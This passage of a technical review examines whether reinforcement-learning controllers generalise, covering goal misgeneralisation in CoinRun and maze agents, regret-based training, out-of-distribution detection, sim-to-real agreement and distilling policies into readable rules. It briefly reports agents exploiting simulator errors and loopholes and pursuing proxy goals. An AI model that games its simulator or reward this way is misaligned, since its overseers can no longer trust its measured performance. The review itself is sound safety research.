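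The researchers had to find both the sign $s$ and the strength $\alpha$ by trial for each task. If $v$ simply meant "failure" to the network, pushing away from it would always help, and they would not have needed to search for the sign. With the best settings, average success on 15 altered tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, but this improvement doesn't show what $v$ represents. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) makes the general point that a direction can work well for controlling a network without being the quantity the network actually uses.

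*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an intervention that steers one model may not work in another model or setting. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a vector could shift between models and between tasks. Anyone who relies on a feature called "gripper closing next" would therefore need to check that the name still fits whenever the robot gets a new task or more training.

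## Does a learned strategy hold up in new conditions?

When conditions change, a controller's strategy may keep working. The controller may also lose its competence, as when a racing drone misses a gate and crashes, or stay competent but do the wrong thing, as when the drone flies the old course perfectly after the gates have moved.

When a controller competently pursues the wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it in trained networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it may be more dangerous than incompetence, because incompetence risks only accidents. Unlike reward hacking, which earns a high reward, goal misgeneralisation earns a low reward in new conditions, even if the reward function is correct.

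Langosco and colleagues define the term by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first explanation averages over rewards $R$ that the controller might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed rules $d$ for reacting to an observation. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibilities of each reward or rule. A controller misgeneralises if it earns little reward and the first explanation fits its behaviour better. On scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered. The sums are intractable for larger tasks, so in practice researchers judge by watching what the controller does.

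### Two strategies with the same training record

Suppose a controller starts in the middle of a corridor eleven squares long and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is always on the rightmost square during training. "Go to the coin" and "go right" both produce five steps to the right and earn the same 10 points. The algorithm therefore receives identical data from both, and training ten times longer in this corridor would not favor either. But if someone moves the coin to the far left, only "go to the coin" still earns the points.

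The strategy the network learns therefore depends on something other than the reward. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

If the coin is on the left in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training corridors, going right earns $10(1-\alpha)$ points on average. The two strategies now have different average returns, but when $\alpha$ is 2% the difference is only 0.2 points out of 10, so a training run that stops slightly short of the best return could still end with either strategy.

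### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained controllers on it with PPO for 200 million steps, using 100,000 levels. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

They then put the coin in random places. The controller still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, since the controller missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the controller missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level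 was enough for the controller to find coins anywhere.

"Run to the end" could mean moving right or moving to the wall. To test which the controller had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The controller reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so "move right" is the better description. Yet the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin: moving right in the controller's behavior, and reaching the wall in its value function. Predicting the controller's movement from the value function would have given the wrong answer.

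The same team found similar behaviour in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, controllers earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

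### The same training with a different random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained a controller to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it relied more on colour than on shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 controllers to find out why. They first noticed that shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. Even after they fixed this, most controllers chose the gem, probably because a digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green. A controller can therefore detect a yellow line in either the red or the green part of the image, and nothing in training favours one over the other.

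When a green line replaced the red one, many of the 100 controllers preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The controllers differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most were still fully competent. A trained controller took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with about 96 for random movement. The same controllers had agreed fairly well when the line was red, so agreement between seeds in one new condition is poor evidence of agreement in another.

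The colour explanation is incomplete. In a simpler version with black backgrounds, the strength of controllers' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line. There were also outliers. Of 512 controllers trained to find a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.

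If such a controller appears on average once in 512 runs, a study with five seeds has about a 1% chance of including one, and a study would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance. The true rate could be quite different, because this estimate is based on one case that the researchers found by searching for oddities. Still, the usual handful of seeds isn't enough to rule out rare behaviour of this kind.

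Controllers with nearly identical training scores can perform very differently in new conditions. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), networks trained to copy an existing controller scored 1.17 in training, with a spread of about 0.001. In new test conditions they averaged 0.78, with a spread of 0.11. Combining 100 such networks into one controller raised the test score to 0.98.

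*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a single training run can hint at which tasks vary most between runs. Some algorithms train two value estimators, or critics, side by side. Across 18 simulated tasks, the early disagreement between the two critics in one run accounted for 77% of the variation in how much value estimates differed across ten separate runs. This result concerns estimates of return under familiar conditions. Controllers with similar estimates there can still choose different objects in a new maze.

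### How many exceptions does training need?

In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of training levels to separate the intended goal from a substitute, but the share needed differs between games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. With ordinary random sampling of levels, controllers pursued the substitute until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

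They also proved that this can happen whenever the share is small enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops within $\epsilon$ of the best average return, a controller that pursues the substitute everywhere can meet that stopping condition when the share $\alpha \le \epsilon$. In the corridor, a controller trained to within 1% of the best return might still go right every time if only 1% of the coins are on the left. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a controller, only that one can meet the condition.

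Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the shortfall from the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the return of controller $\pi$ on that level. A controller that always goes right loses only 0.1 points on average when 1% of coins are on the left, but its regret on each of those corridors is the full 10 points. An algorithm that looks for high regret will keep presenting them until the controller learns to go to the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a controller whose worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\epsilon$ of the best return under any mix of the available levels.

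Practical versions only approximate this. The best one edits existing levels to make similar ones. In these experiments, it used a maze-solving program to calculate the best possible return, and it worked in all three games for every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Most tasks have no such program, and the usual substitute is the highest return achieved on that level during training. In the keys-and-chests game, controllers rarely achieved a high return by luck, so this estimate was misleading and the method did worse than random sampling.

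The designer doesn't have to know in advance which levels matter, but the level generator has to be able to produce them. If the generator never moves the coin, selecting levels by regret can't find levels where the coin has moved. The reward also has to be right in those rare levels, which is a strong assumption given how many published rewards have flaws.

### Forecasting a goal from the training history

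Since the final reward doesn't determine the goal, looking at everything the controller learned earlier might help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 controllers to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned one target, and others learned two in sequence. Each controller then faced each of 276 pairs of objects 100 times. The pairs included colours and shapes that had never been targets.

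A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, was enough to predict which object a controller would reach more often, with 90% accuracy on the remaining pairs. Earlier targets still influenced the controllers' choices after training on a new one.

Brown and Young's forecasting method gives each feature, such as "red" or "cross", a weight in a vector $w$. An object's value is the sum of its features' weights. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on a target with features $\phi$ changes the weights to roughly

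$$w' = w + \frac{V - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $V$ is the value at which learning levels off. Starting from zero, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" $V/2$ each. A black cross is then already worth $V/2$, so further training on it has to add only another $V/2$, split between "black" and "cross". The final weights are $V/2$ for red, $3V/4$ for cross and $V/4$ for black. The method therefore predicts that this controller will prefer a red ring to a black one, although its most recent target was black.

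The full method also estimates how noticeable each feature is and how easily the network confuses one feature with another. It fitted the data better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried, and a version fitted only to controllers with one target could predict the choices of controllers with two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so the order seems to matter less than the set of past targets.

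This does forecast behaviour in new conditions, but only for one kind of network in one kind of maze. Each training history was run with a single seed, so the results don't show how much two runs with the same history would differ. Shape usually influenced these controllers more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw. The difference may come from details such as image size and colour encoding. An engineer would have to fit the method again for each new set-up.

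### Extending the range of a robot

With physical machines, the worry is more often that the controller will perform badly in new conditions. Domain randomisation helps by varying the conditions during training, so that fewer are new to the controller later. But Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, note that there is no clear guidance on how to design it. Engineers usually find out whether they randomised enough by running the controller on the real machine, which risks the failures they wanted to avoid.

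Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, measured how much random starting positions help a humanoid robot get onto a box. The controller learned partly by imitating one recorded human motion for each skill and partly by reaching random goals from random starts, with no reward for imitation. Training also varied friction and the masses of the robot's parts. For the varied starts in the table, the researchers shifted the robot by up to two metres forwards or backwards and one metre sideways, and turned it by up to 45 degrees. The figures are success rates in simulation:

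| Training | Jump, usual start | Jump, varied start | Climb, usual start | Climb, varied start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follow the recording | 98% | 17% | 92% | 57% |
| Task reward only | 100% | 54% | 100% | 53% |
| Imitation without random goals and starts | 99% | 27% | 97% | 53% |
| Imitation with random goals and starts | 100% | 62% | 100% | 76% |

All four controllers look nearly equal from the usual start. The last two rows show what the random goals and starts added. Even the best controller failed in more than a third of the jumps from varied starts. Some of these starts probably fell within the training range, because the controller had trained on a wide range of positions, although Wang and colleagues describe them as very different from those in training. The success rate outside that range could therefore be lower than 62%.

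If the controller that follows the recording starts too close to the box, it fails by trying to jump backwards to rejoin the recorded motion. This failure is partly a loss of balance, but it also resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the controller is still doing what it learned to do.

On the real robot, a 35-kilogram Unitree G1, the best controller walked to the box before jumping when it started far away, and jumped at once when it started close enough. The walking and the jumping came from the human recording, so only the choice of whether to walk first is emergent. This choice is easy to predict from the reward, which penalises distance from the goal at every step, because a nearby robot gains nothing by walking first. The hardware results are examples, without a success rate.

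### Adapting while running

A controller can also adjust to new conditions as it meets them, which researchers call online adaptation. One way is to infer the conditions from recent readings while the network's weights stay fixed. Bouaouda, Boutayeb and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies*, gave their controller the last four lengths of a cable and the current in its motor. If $m$ is the mass of the cable, $L$ its length, $T$ the motor's pull and $F$ the pull from the other end, then

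$$m\ddot{L} = F - T$$

The controller can infer $T$ from the current and the acceleration $\ddot{L}$ from the recent cable lengths. It can therefore estimate the load $F$ without a load sensor, and pull harder when the load is heavier. It trained with a one-kilogram platform and also coped with platforms of 0.5 to 2 kilograms. However, a conventional controller without the history of cable lengths coped with them too, so the test doesn't show that the history was responsible.

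Another way is to keep training the controller for the new conditions. In *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game it uses, a controller trained further on levels with the coin in new places. It learned to go for the coin without any information about reward on those levels. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilds a robot's new workplace in simulation and generates training data there. Both methods change the controller after its original tests, so those tests were done on a different version from the one now running.

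### When the design absorbs the change

The cable study's main result concerns a bigger change. Its robots move a platform by winding cables on motors fixed around the workspace. A conventional controller receives the state of the whole robot and commands all the motors together. Bouaouda and colleagues instead trained one small network that controls a single motor and used a copy for every motor. A formula gives each copy its target cable length:

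$$l_k = \lVert A_k - p \rVert$$

where $A_k$ is the position of motor $k$ and $p$ is where the platform should go.

The researchers trained both kinds of controller only on a simulated four-cable robot moving in a plane. When they changed the dimensions of the workspace, the conventional controller could not follow its target path, but the single-motor network still could. The network also worked on a simulated eight-cable robot, for which a conventional controller has the wrong number of inputs and outputs. On a real eight-motor robot moving in three dimensions, the network kept the platform within four centimetres of its target.

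The study's summary table lists the conventional controller as able to handle other layouts, but according to the text, this applies only to small changes with the same number of motors. The comparison is still convincing. The formula handles the new layout, so each network has nearly the same job as before, which is to bring one cable to a given length. This is a good way to build a robot, but the networks did not have to generalise very far, so it is weak evidence that learned strategies work in new conditions by themselves. The method also depends on an exact formula, and the tests covered only platforms small enough to treat as a point.

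In *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities*, Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues (2026) took this idea further with a controller that involved no learning. They built it from four known physical relationships, such as the faster apparent movement of nearby objects. The simulated robot had to keep a set distance from a target, and it behaved appropriately in 16 of 17 conditions that nobody had considered during design. They could also prove that it failed in the other one because it lacked the measurements to work out its own speed, a kind of explanation that is rarely available for a trained network.

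### Is it like the training data?

One way to predict failure is to check how closely new conditions resemble those in training. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a method that raises an alarm when a robot receives a series of unfamiliar observations and its choice of action is also uncertain. The method needs only a few successful runs for calibration. It gives warnings during operation, but the same check can be made beforehand with recordings from the new site.

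The check can miss changes that matter but don't show in a photograph, such as a change in a floor's friction. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) therefore compares transitions, meaning what happens after each action. This should reveal a slippery floor, but only after the robot has moved on it.

Similarity also doesn't show which failure to expect. A coin in the middle of a level and a new background are both unfamiliar, even though the background makes no difference. Measuring the CoinRun controller's uncertainty probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since it ran straight to the end. And checking similarity requires the training data, which a buyer may not have. *CORE-RL* (2026) avoids this requirement by testing a finished controller under increasing noise, without knowing how it was trained.

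### Do several networks agree?

If several networks trained on the same data give different answers, at least some of them are wrong. Danesh and colleagues use this disagreement as a check before deployment. They train a group of critics to agree on data from the normal simulator and to disagree on data from a more heavily randomised one. They then run the critics on a small set of recordings from the target environment and, if the critics disagree too much, widen the randomisation and train further.

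They support this with a proposition that any change in a physical parameter outside the training range changes the true returns. That can't hold for every parameter, since the friction of a wall the robot never touches doesn't affect its return. More importantly, the critics might all fail to detect a change that does affect it.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found this kind of shared error in world models. They trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block, then changed the physics in the middle of 200 runs. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, while disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, below its normal false-alarm rate of 5%. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on the physics,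 raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

The models used the block's position from the images but did not use its response to earlier pushes, which would show a change in friction. All three had this gap, so Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied group of models to help. Comparing each prediction with what happened next worked better, and the prediction error doubled on the slippery floor. But this error can be measured only after the robot has acted.

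These were predictors, not controllers, but the corridor suggests that controllers can have the same problem. If ten controllers have all learned to go right, they will all go right even when the coin is on the left, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Disagreement between runs would have been useful for the green line and the yellow gem, where different seeds led to different choices, because it can show that training left a choice open.

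### Does the simulator match the hardware?

Engineers can also run a controller in a simulation of the new conditions. Several recent studies report that controllers that succeed more often in simulation also tend to succeed more often in real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real success rates across eight robot controllers, using a learned simulator. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real trials. Most controllers in these studies learned by copying demonstrations, so the figures may not apply to reinforcement learning, where controllers can learn to exploit a simulator's errors.

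How closely simulated results match real ones depends on the physics involved. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), results from a standard simulator correlated with real results at 0.649 for pushing a block and 0.237 for routing a rope. The match also depends on the controllers. In *H2RBench* (2026), the correlation fell from 0.971 to 0.894 when the training data included human demonstrations as well as robot ones.

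A high correlation means that the simulator ranks controllers well, but it can still misjudge how often they will succeed. In *DREAM*, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, yet simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) slightly overestimated how well controllers would perform. *DREAM* also compared only three controllers on each task, and a random ranking of three is correct one time in six. In the acrobot competition, controllers with nearly equal simulated scores performed very differently on the real machine.

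Even a perfect simulator covers only the conditions it is given. If the coin is at the end of the level in both the simulated and the real tests, a controller that always goes right will succeed in both, and the results will match. To find the problem, a person or a deliberate search for failures has to move the coin.

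## Can a learned strategy be rewritten as rules people can check?

If the CoinRun controller were the written rule "go right", people could find its fault by reading it, without having to move the coin, because the rule doesn't mention the coin. Researchers can get a readable controller in two ways. They can train a neural network as usual and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree, a formula or a short program, which they call distillation. They can also search for a readable controller directly, which is how a genetic search produced the acrobot's rule list.

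### Copying a network into a tree

The yes-or-no questions in a decision tree for control end in an action, not in the name of a strategy as they did for the fuel-pod game. A popular way to build such a tree is VIPER, an algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*:

1. Run the trained network, called the teacher, and record its states and actions.
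2. Fit a tree to these pairs.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
4. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would take there, and add them to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data, and repeat from step 3.
6. Keep the tree that performs best.

The tree's mistakes lead to states that the teacher never visits. Without steps 3 and 4, the data would contain no examples of how to recover.

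This loop comes from an older method, DAgger. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight is

$$V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the teacher's expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ first and then carries on as usual. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action.

VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. In a cart-pole balancing task and two versions of Pong, VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and scored as well as the networks. A computer can check a tree with several hundred nodes, but a person would struggle to read it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't offer the best performance for their size.

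### Why matching actions is not enough

If a copy matches its teacher on 99% of steps and the mismatches are independent, only about 13% of 200-step runs will have no mismatches. Many mismatches do no harm because later actions correct them, but one at the wrong moment can make a run fail.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task of $T$ steps in which the teacher earns $T$ points. One copy disagrees with the teacher on only a few steps per run, however long the run, and earns nothing. Another disagrees on a fixed share of all steps and loses less than one point. The exact loss is

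$$J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{copy}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the states and actions from the copy's own runs. A test that compares actions only on the teacher's recordings measures neither the cost of each mismatch nor what happens in the states that follow it.

Two controllers with equal returns can behave differently. In the student project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a pole-balancing network into a tree with at most seven questions per decision. The tree matched the network's maximum score, keeping the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs. But the network used small, smooth forces and held the pole almost still, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, so the pole rocked. A tree this size has at most 128 possible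 outputs, so it can't reduce its force smoothly as the pole comes upright. The reward was one point per step and didn't account for motor wear.

Distillation often reduces performance too. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) used data from a Belgian offshore wind farm to simulate its imbalance costs, the charges for delivering more or less power than planned. A neural network cut these costs by 93% and the readable copy cut them by 82%, so the remaining cost was more than twice as high with the copy. The copy still outperformed a distilled decision tree and the price-threshold rule that the industry often uses.

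### Searching for a formula

A direct search doesn't have to imitate a network that may be hard to imitate. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, evolved formulas for balancing a pole on a cart. One was

$$u = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\dot\theta + \rho + 0.94\,\dot\rho$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\rho$ the cart's position. It has the same form as a standard controller from control theory, and its penalty was slightly lower, at 2.73 compared with 3.01. Neural networks that the same study evolved averaged 2.83.

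For a real cart with noisy sensors, the search produced

$$u_t = 25\,\theta_t - F + \dot\rho_{t-1} + \rho_{t-7}, \qquad F = \frac{\theta_{t-9}}{\dot\theta_{t-8} + 0.65}$$

This formula balanced the pole at the first attempt, and Hein and colleagues describe it as interpretable. But reading it reveals a danger that the successful demonstration did not. The fraction $F$ divides by zero when the angular velocity is −0.65. At −0.64 the term $-F$ equals −100 times the angle, and at −0.66 it equals +100 times the angle. Both values far outweigh the main term. The velocity here is the change in angle per time step. If the angles are in degrees, a falling pole could easily reach 0.65 per step. If they are in radians, the pole would have to turn 37 degrees in one step, so the flaw is probably harmless.

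Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, used a language model to write about 10,000 short programs for swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor. Each prompt contained two of the best programs so far and requested a better one. The winner amounts to

$$u = \begin{cases} -5\,\theta - 0.9\,\dot\theta & \text{if } |\theta| < 0.5\\ \operatorname{sign}(\dot\theta) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

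where $\theta$ is the angle from upright in radians and $u$ is the torque as a fraction of the motor's maximum, capped at 1 in either direction. The second line is the acrobot's pumping strategy. Near the top, $-5\,\theta$ pushes the pendulum back towards upright and $-0.9\,\dot\theta$ slows it down.

The first line also has a weakness. Let $G$ be the torque that would hold the pendulum level. Near upright, gravity tips the pendulum with a torque of about $G\theta$, and the rule pushes back with five times the motor's maximum torque times $\theta$. The rule can therefore balance the pendulum only if the motor's maximum exceeds $G/5$. In the standard simulation, a one-kilogram weight hangs on a half-metre rod, so $G$ is 4.9 newton metres, and the motor's maximum is 1. The margin is about 2%, so a slightly heavier weight would make the pendulum fall. Bosio and Mueller give the motor's maximum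 as one sixth of $G$, and at exactly that strength the rule would fail. The weakness is easy to calculate from the formula, but someone who only glanced at it would miss the problem and see a sensible balancing rule.

### Coding agents that write flow controllers

Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, have made this kind of search much more powerful. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, gave agents 13 simulated flow-control tasks and the same number of simulator steps as reinforcement learning. The agents could not use neural networks. They wrote a controller, ran it, studied the recordings and revised it. At the end, they removed parts that didn't help. Their best controllers beat the best neural network in eight tasks, matched it in two and did worse in three.

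One task concerns a thin film of liquid flowing down a surface, where small waves grow as they travel. Five jets have to keep the film flat. For each jet $j$, the controller receives a window of flow-rate readings from just upstream, where 1 is the undisturbed value. It calculates

$$\sigma_j = (\text{mean} - 1) - 0.58\,(\text{last} - \text{first}) + 0.92\left(\text{middle} - \tfrac{\text{first} + \text{last}}{2}\right) - 0.23\,(\text{last} - 1)$$

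$$\tilde a_{j,t} = -0.35 \times 0.95^{\,j-1}\,\sigma_{j,t-11} + 0.03$$

$$a_{j,t} = 0.84\,a_{j,t-1} + 0.16\,\tilde a_{j,t}$$

and sends $a_{j,t}$ to the jet. Between the second and third lines, it replaces values of $\tilde a$ smaller than 0.05 with zero and limits the rest to between −1 and 1.

| Part of the rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| mean − 1 | Measures the excess flow in the window |
| last − first | Measures the slope of the wave |
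| middle − average of the ends | Measures its curvature, which is positive at a crest |
| last − 1 | Adjusts for the excess flow at one end of the window |
| −0.35 | Makes the jet oppose the disturbance |
| $0.95^{\,j-1}$ | Makes each jet 5% weaker than the one before |
| $t-11$ | Waits 11 steps for the wave to reach the jet |
| 0.03 | Adds a small constant push |
| 0.16 and 0.84 | Blend the new command with the previous one, so that the jet changes smoothly |

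Garnier and colleagues conclude from the curvature term that the shape of the wave is more informative than the flow rate itself. The formula doesn't really support this. The four features overlap, and collecting the terms gives

$$\sigma_j = \text{mean} + 0.12\,\text{first} + 0.92\,\text{middle} - 1.27\,\text{last} - 0.77$$

This is the same rule written without the curvature, and the controller now seems to compare the middle of the window with its end. A formula specifies what the controller computes, but people can group its terms in different ways and interpret each grouping differently.

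There is better evidence for the delay. Smoothing also delays the jet's response, by $0.84/0.16$ or about 5 steps on average, so the total delay is about 16 steps. When the agent adapted the rule to ten jets, it cut the explicit delay to 8 steps and raised the smoothing constant to 0.90, which delays the response by another 9 steps, for a total of 17. Both constants changed considerably but the total delay hardly changed, as one would expect if the waves' travel time determines it. The taper changed from 0.95 to 1.03, which makes later jets stronger instead of weaker, so it probably has no deep physical meaning.

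### A rule for a turbulent channel

In a three-dimensional turbulent channel, the agent's controller reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best neural network. At each point on the two walls, it calculates

$$s = -0.26\,\hat v + 0.21\,\hat u$$

where $v$ is the velocity perpendicular to the wall and $u$ the velocity along the channel. The hats mean that the controller subtracts the average for that wall and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages each value with its neighbours, subtracts the mean so that blowing and suction balance, and caps the result at 0.30 in either direction.

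The $\hat v$ term opposes fluid moving towards or away from the wall. Engineers have designed controllers on this principle, called opposition control, since the 1990s. The $\hat u$ term responds to fluid that moves along the wall faster or slower than average. Garnier and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, and every removal lowered the score. Removing the scaling lowered it more than removing the $\hat u$ term.

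The scaling could also keep the controller blowing and sucking just as hard after it had calmed the flow. If the fluctuations fell to a tenth of their size, dividing by the standard deviation would make $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ as large as before, and the controller would increasingly respond to sensor noise. A test that started in fully turbulent flow might never show this.

### Fewer sensors, longer runs and loopholes

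To see how much information the search needs, the team used a layer of fluid heated from below and reduced the number of sensors from 16 to 12, 8, 4 and 1. Each sensor gives the controller 12 numbers. A neural network trained with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old data, got gradually worse with fewer sensors and then much worse with only one. The agent's controllers performed almost equally well with 4 or more sensors but got worse with one. The agent ran a new search for each sensor layout, so the results show that it can find good rules with few sensors. They don't show whether a finished rule would still work after losing some.

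More information did not help either. In a task with jets on a cylinder, the agent's controller scored −0.12 with the usual sensors. When the agent could also use measurements derived from the whole flow, its best score was −0.33, probably because it had more possible rules to search through.

Some of the 13 controllers are not feedback rules that a person can follow. The fluid-mixing controller switches between two actions every four steps, and the vibrating-body controller follows a different fixed schedule. Both schedules are easy to read, but neither controller uses sensor readings, so they can't respond to a disturbance. The cylinder-jet controller gives every sensor reading its own fitted weight, which makes it hardly more readable than a layer of a neural network.

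Garnier and colleagues prohibited the agents from changing the simulator, reading its hidden variables or copying it to try out actions in advance. They warn that an agent may otherwise exploit loopholes in the simulator. These limits don't prevent a controller from exploiting errors in the simulated physics through its normal actions, as the box-surfing agents did. A readable rule might reveal such an exploit, but only to a reader who knows how the real fluid would behave.

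### The glass-box proposal

In high-speed flow, even experts may find it hard to judge whether a controller is responding to real physics or to errors in the simulation. Shock waves are nearly instantaneous jumps in pressure, and numerical solvers tend to smear them or make them oscillate. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, warns that a controller may learn to stabilise these numerical errors instead of the flow, and argues for controllers that engineers can inspect.

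This perspective article suggests several forms for the controller, including small networks with few inputs, networks made of one-variable curves that people can plot, and formulas or decision trees distilled from larger networks. The inputs would typically be a few wall-pressure readings, preferably converted into physical quantities such as the position of a shock. The article doesn't train a controller, so it can't show how much performance is lost by making one readable or whether readability improves transfer.

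Jagtap expects simpler controllers to perform worse, since they may be unable to represent the subtle nonlinear strategies that make learning attractive, and recommends that studies report both complexity and performance. Jagtap also predicts that a controller based on quantities that matter at every speed will transfer better. That is plausible, but the evidence has to come from other studies.

### Do readable controllers transfer better?

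*Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. The team's agents wrote programs for a simulated swimmer with two joints that had to reach a target in the wake of four cylinders. The team kept five programs and five networks trained with PPO, all of which succeeded in the original setting. It then tested each one in 12 altered settings, moving the target, rearranging or removing cylinders, or changing the flow speed. The programs reached the target in 52 of 60 attempts and the networks in none.

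The difference is large, but readability may not be the cause. The agents could consult notes on how fish swim, and the search rejected programs that relied on a clock or on recognising particular cases. The networks trained in a single setting, and would probably have done better if the target and flow had varied during training.

The best program is 244 lines long, and reading it doesn't show which lines matter, so Sun and colleagues had to remove parts and rerun the simulation. Without steering towards the target, the swimmer never arrived. Without a term that concentrates the steering in one half of each tail beat, it arrived about 13 time units late, on a trip that normally took about 34. Removing several other terms made almost no difference. Some code may never run. A program that Bosio and Mueller evolved for catching a ball in a cup tests whether the cup has moved past 0.8, although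 the cup can't move beyond 0.25. They were able to repair that program by hand, making failures much rarer by adding two lines that lower the cup when the ball is above it.

Results for walking robots are less favourable. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude models an hour per attempt to write controllers for simulated bodies. In nine attempts at each body, the agents met a trained network's speed target and achieved at least 90% of its return once for a one-legged hopper and three times each for a two-legged walker and a humanoid. But most of these controllers fell when conditions changed. All three humanoid controllers fell when the motors were weaker, even though they used textbook walking methods that an engineer could recognise.

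The specification mattered more than the form of the controller. When the humanoid task also required robustness, two of the nine agent-written controllers passed, while a network trained with varied physics and pushes failed. When the pushes were increased to 100 newtons, a network trained with pushes, noise and delays passed, but none of the nine agent-written controllers did. Each network came from a single training run, so the comparison is uncertain.

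### Is the rule what the network does?

If a distilled tree replaces the network, differences between the two don't matter for safety, because the tree is now the controller and people can test it directly. If the network remains the controller, the tree is only a hypothesis about how the network behaves. A tree that matches the network on 99% of ordinary states may be wrong about the unusual states that engineers most want to understand.

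Jagtap proposes testing such explanations by removing sensors. Removing those that an explanation identifies as important should make the network's control worse, and removing the others should not. This checks which inputs the network uses, but it may not distinguish between rules that use the same inputs.

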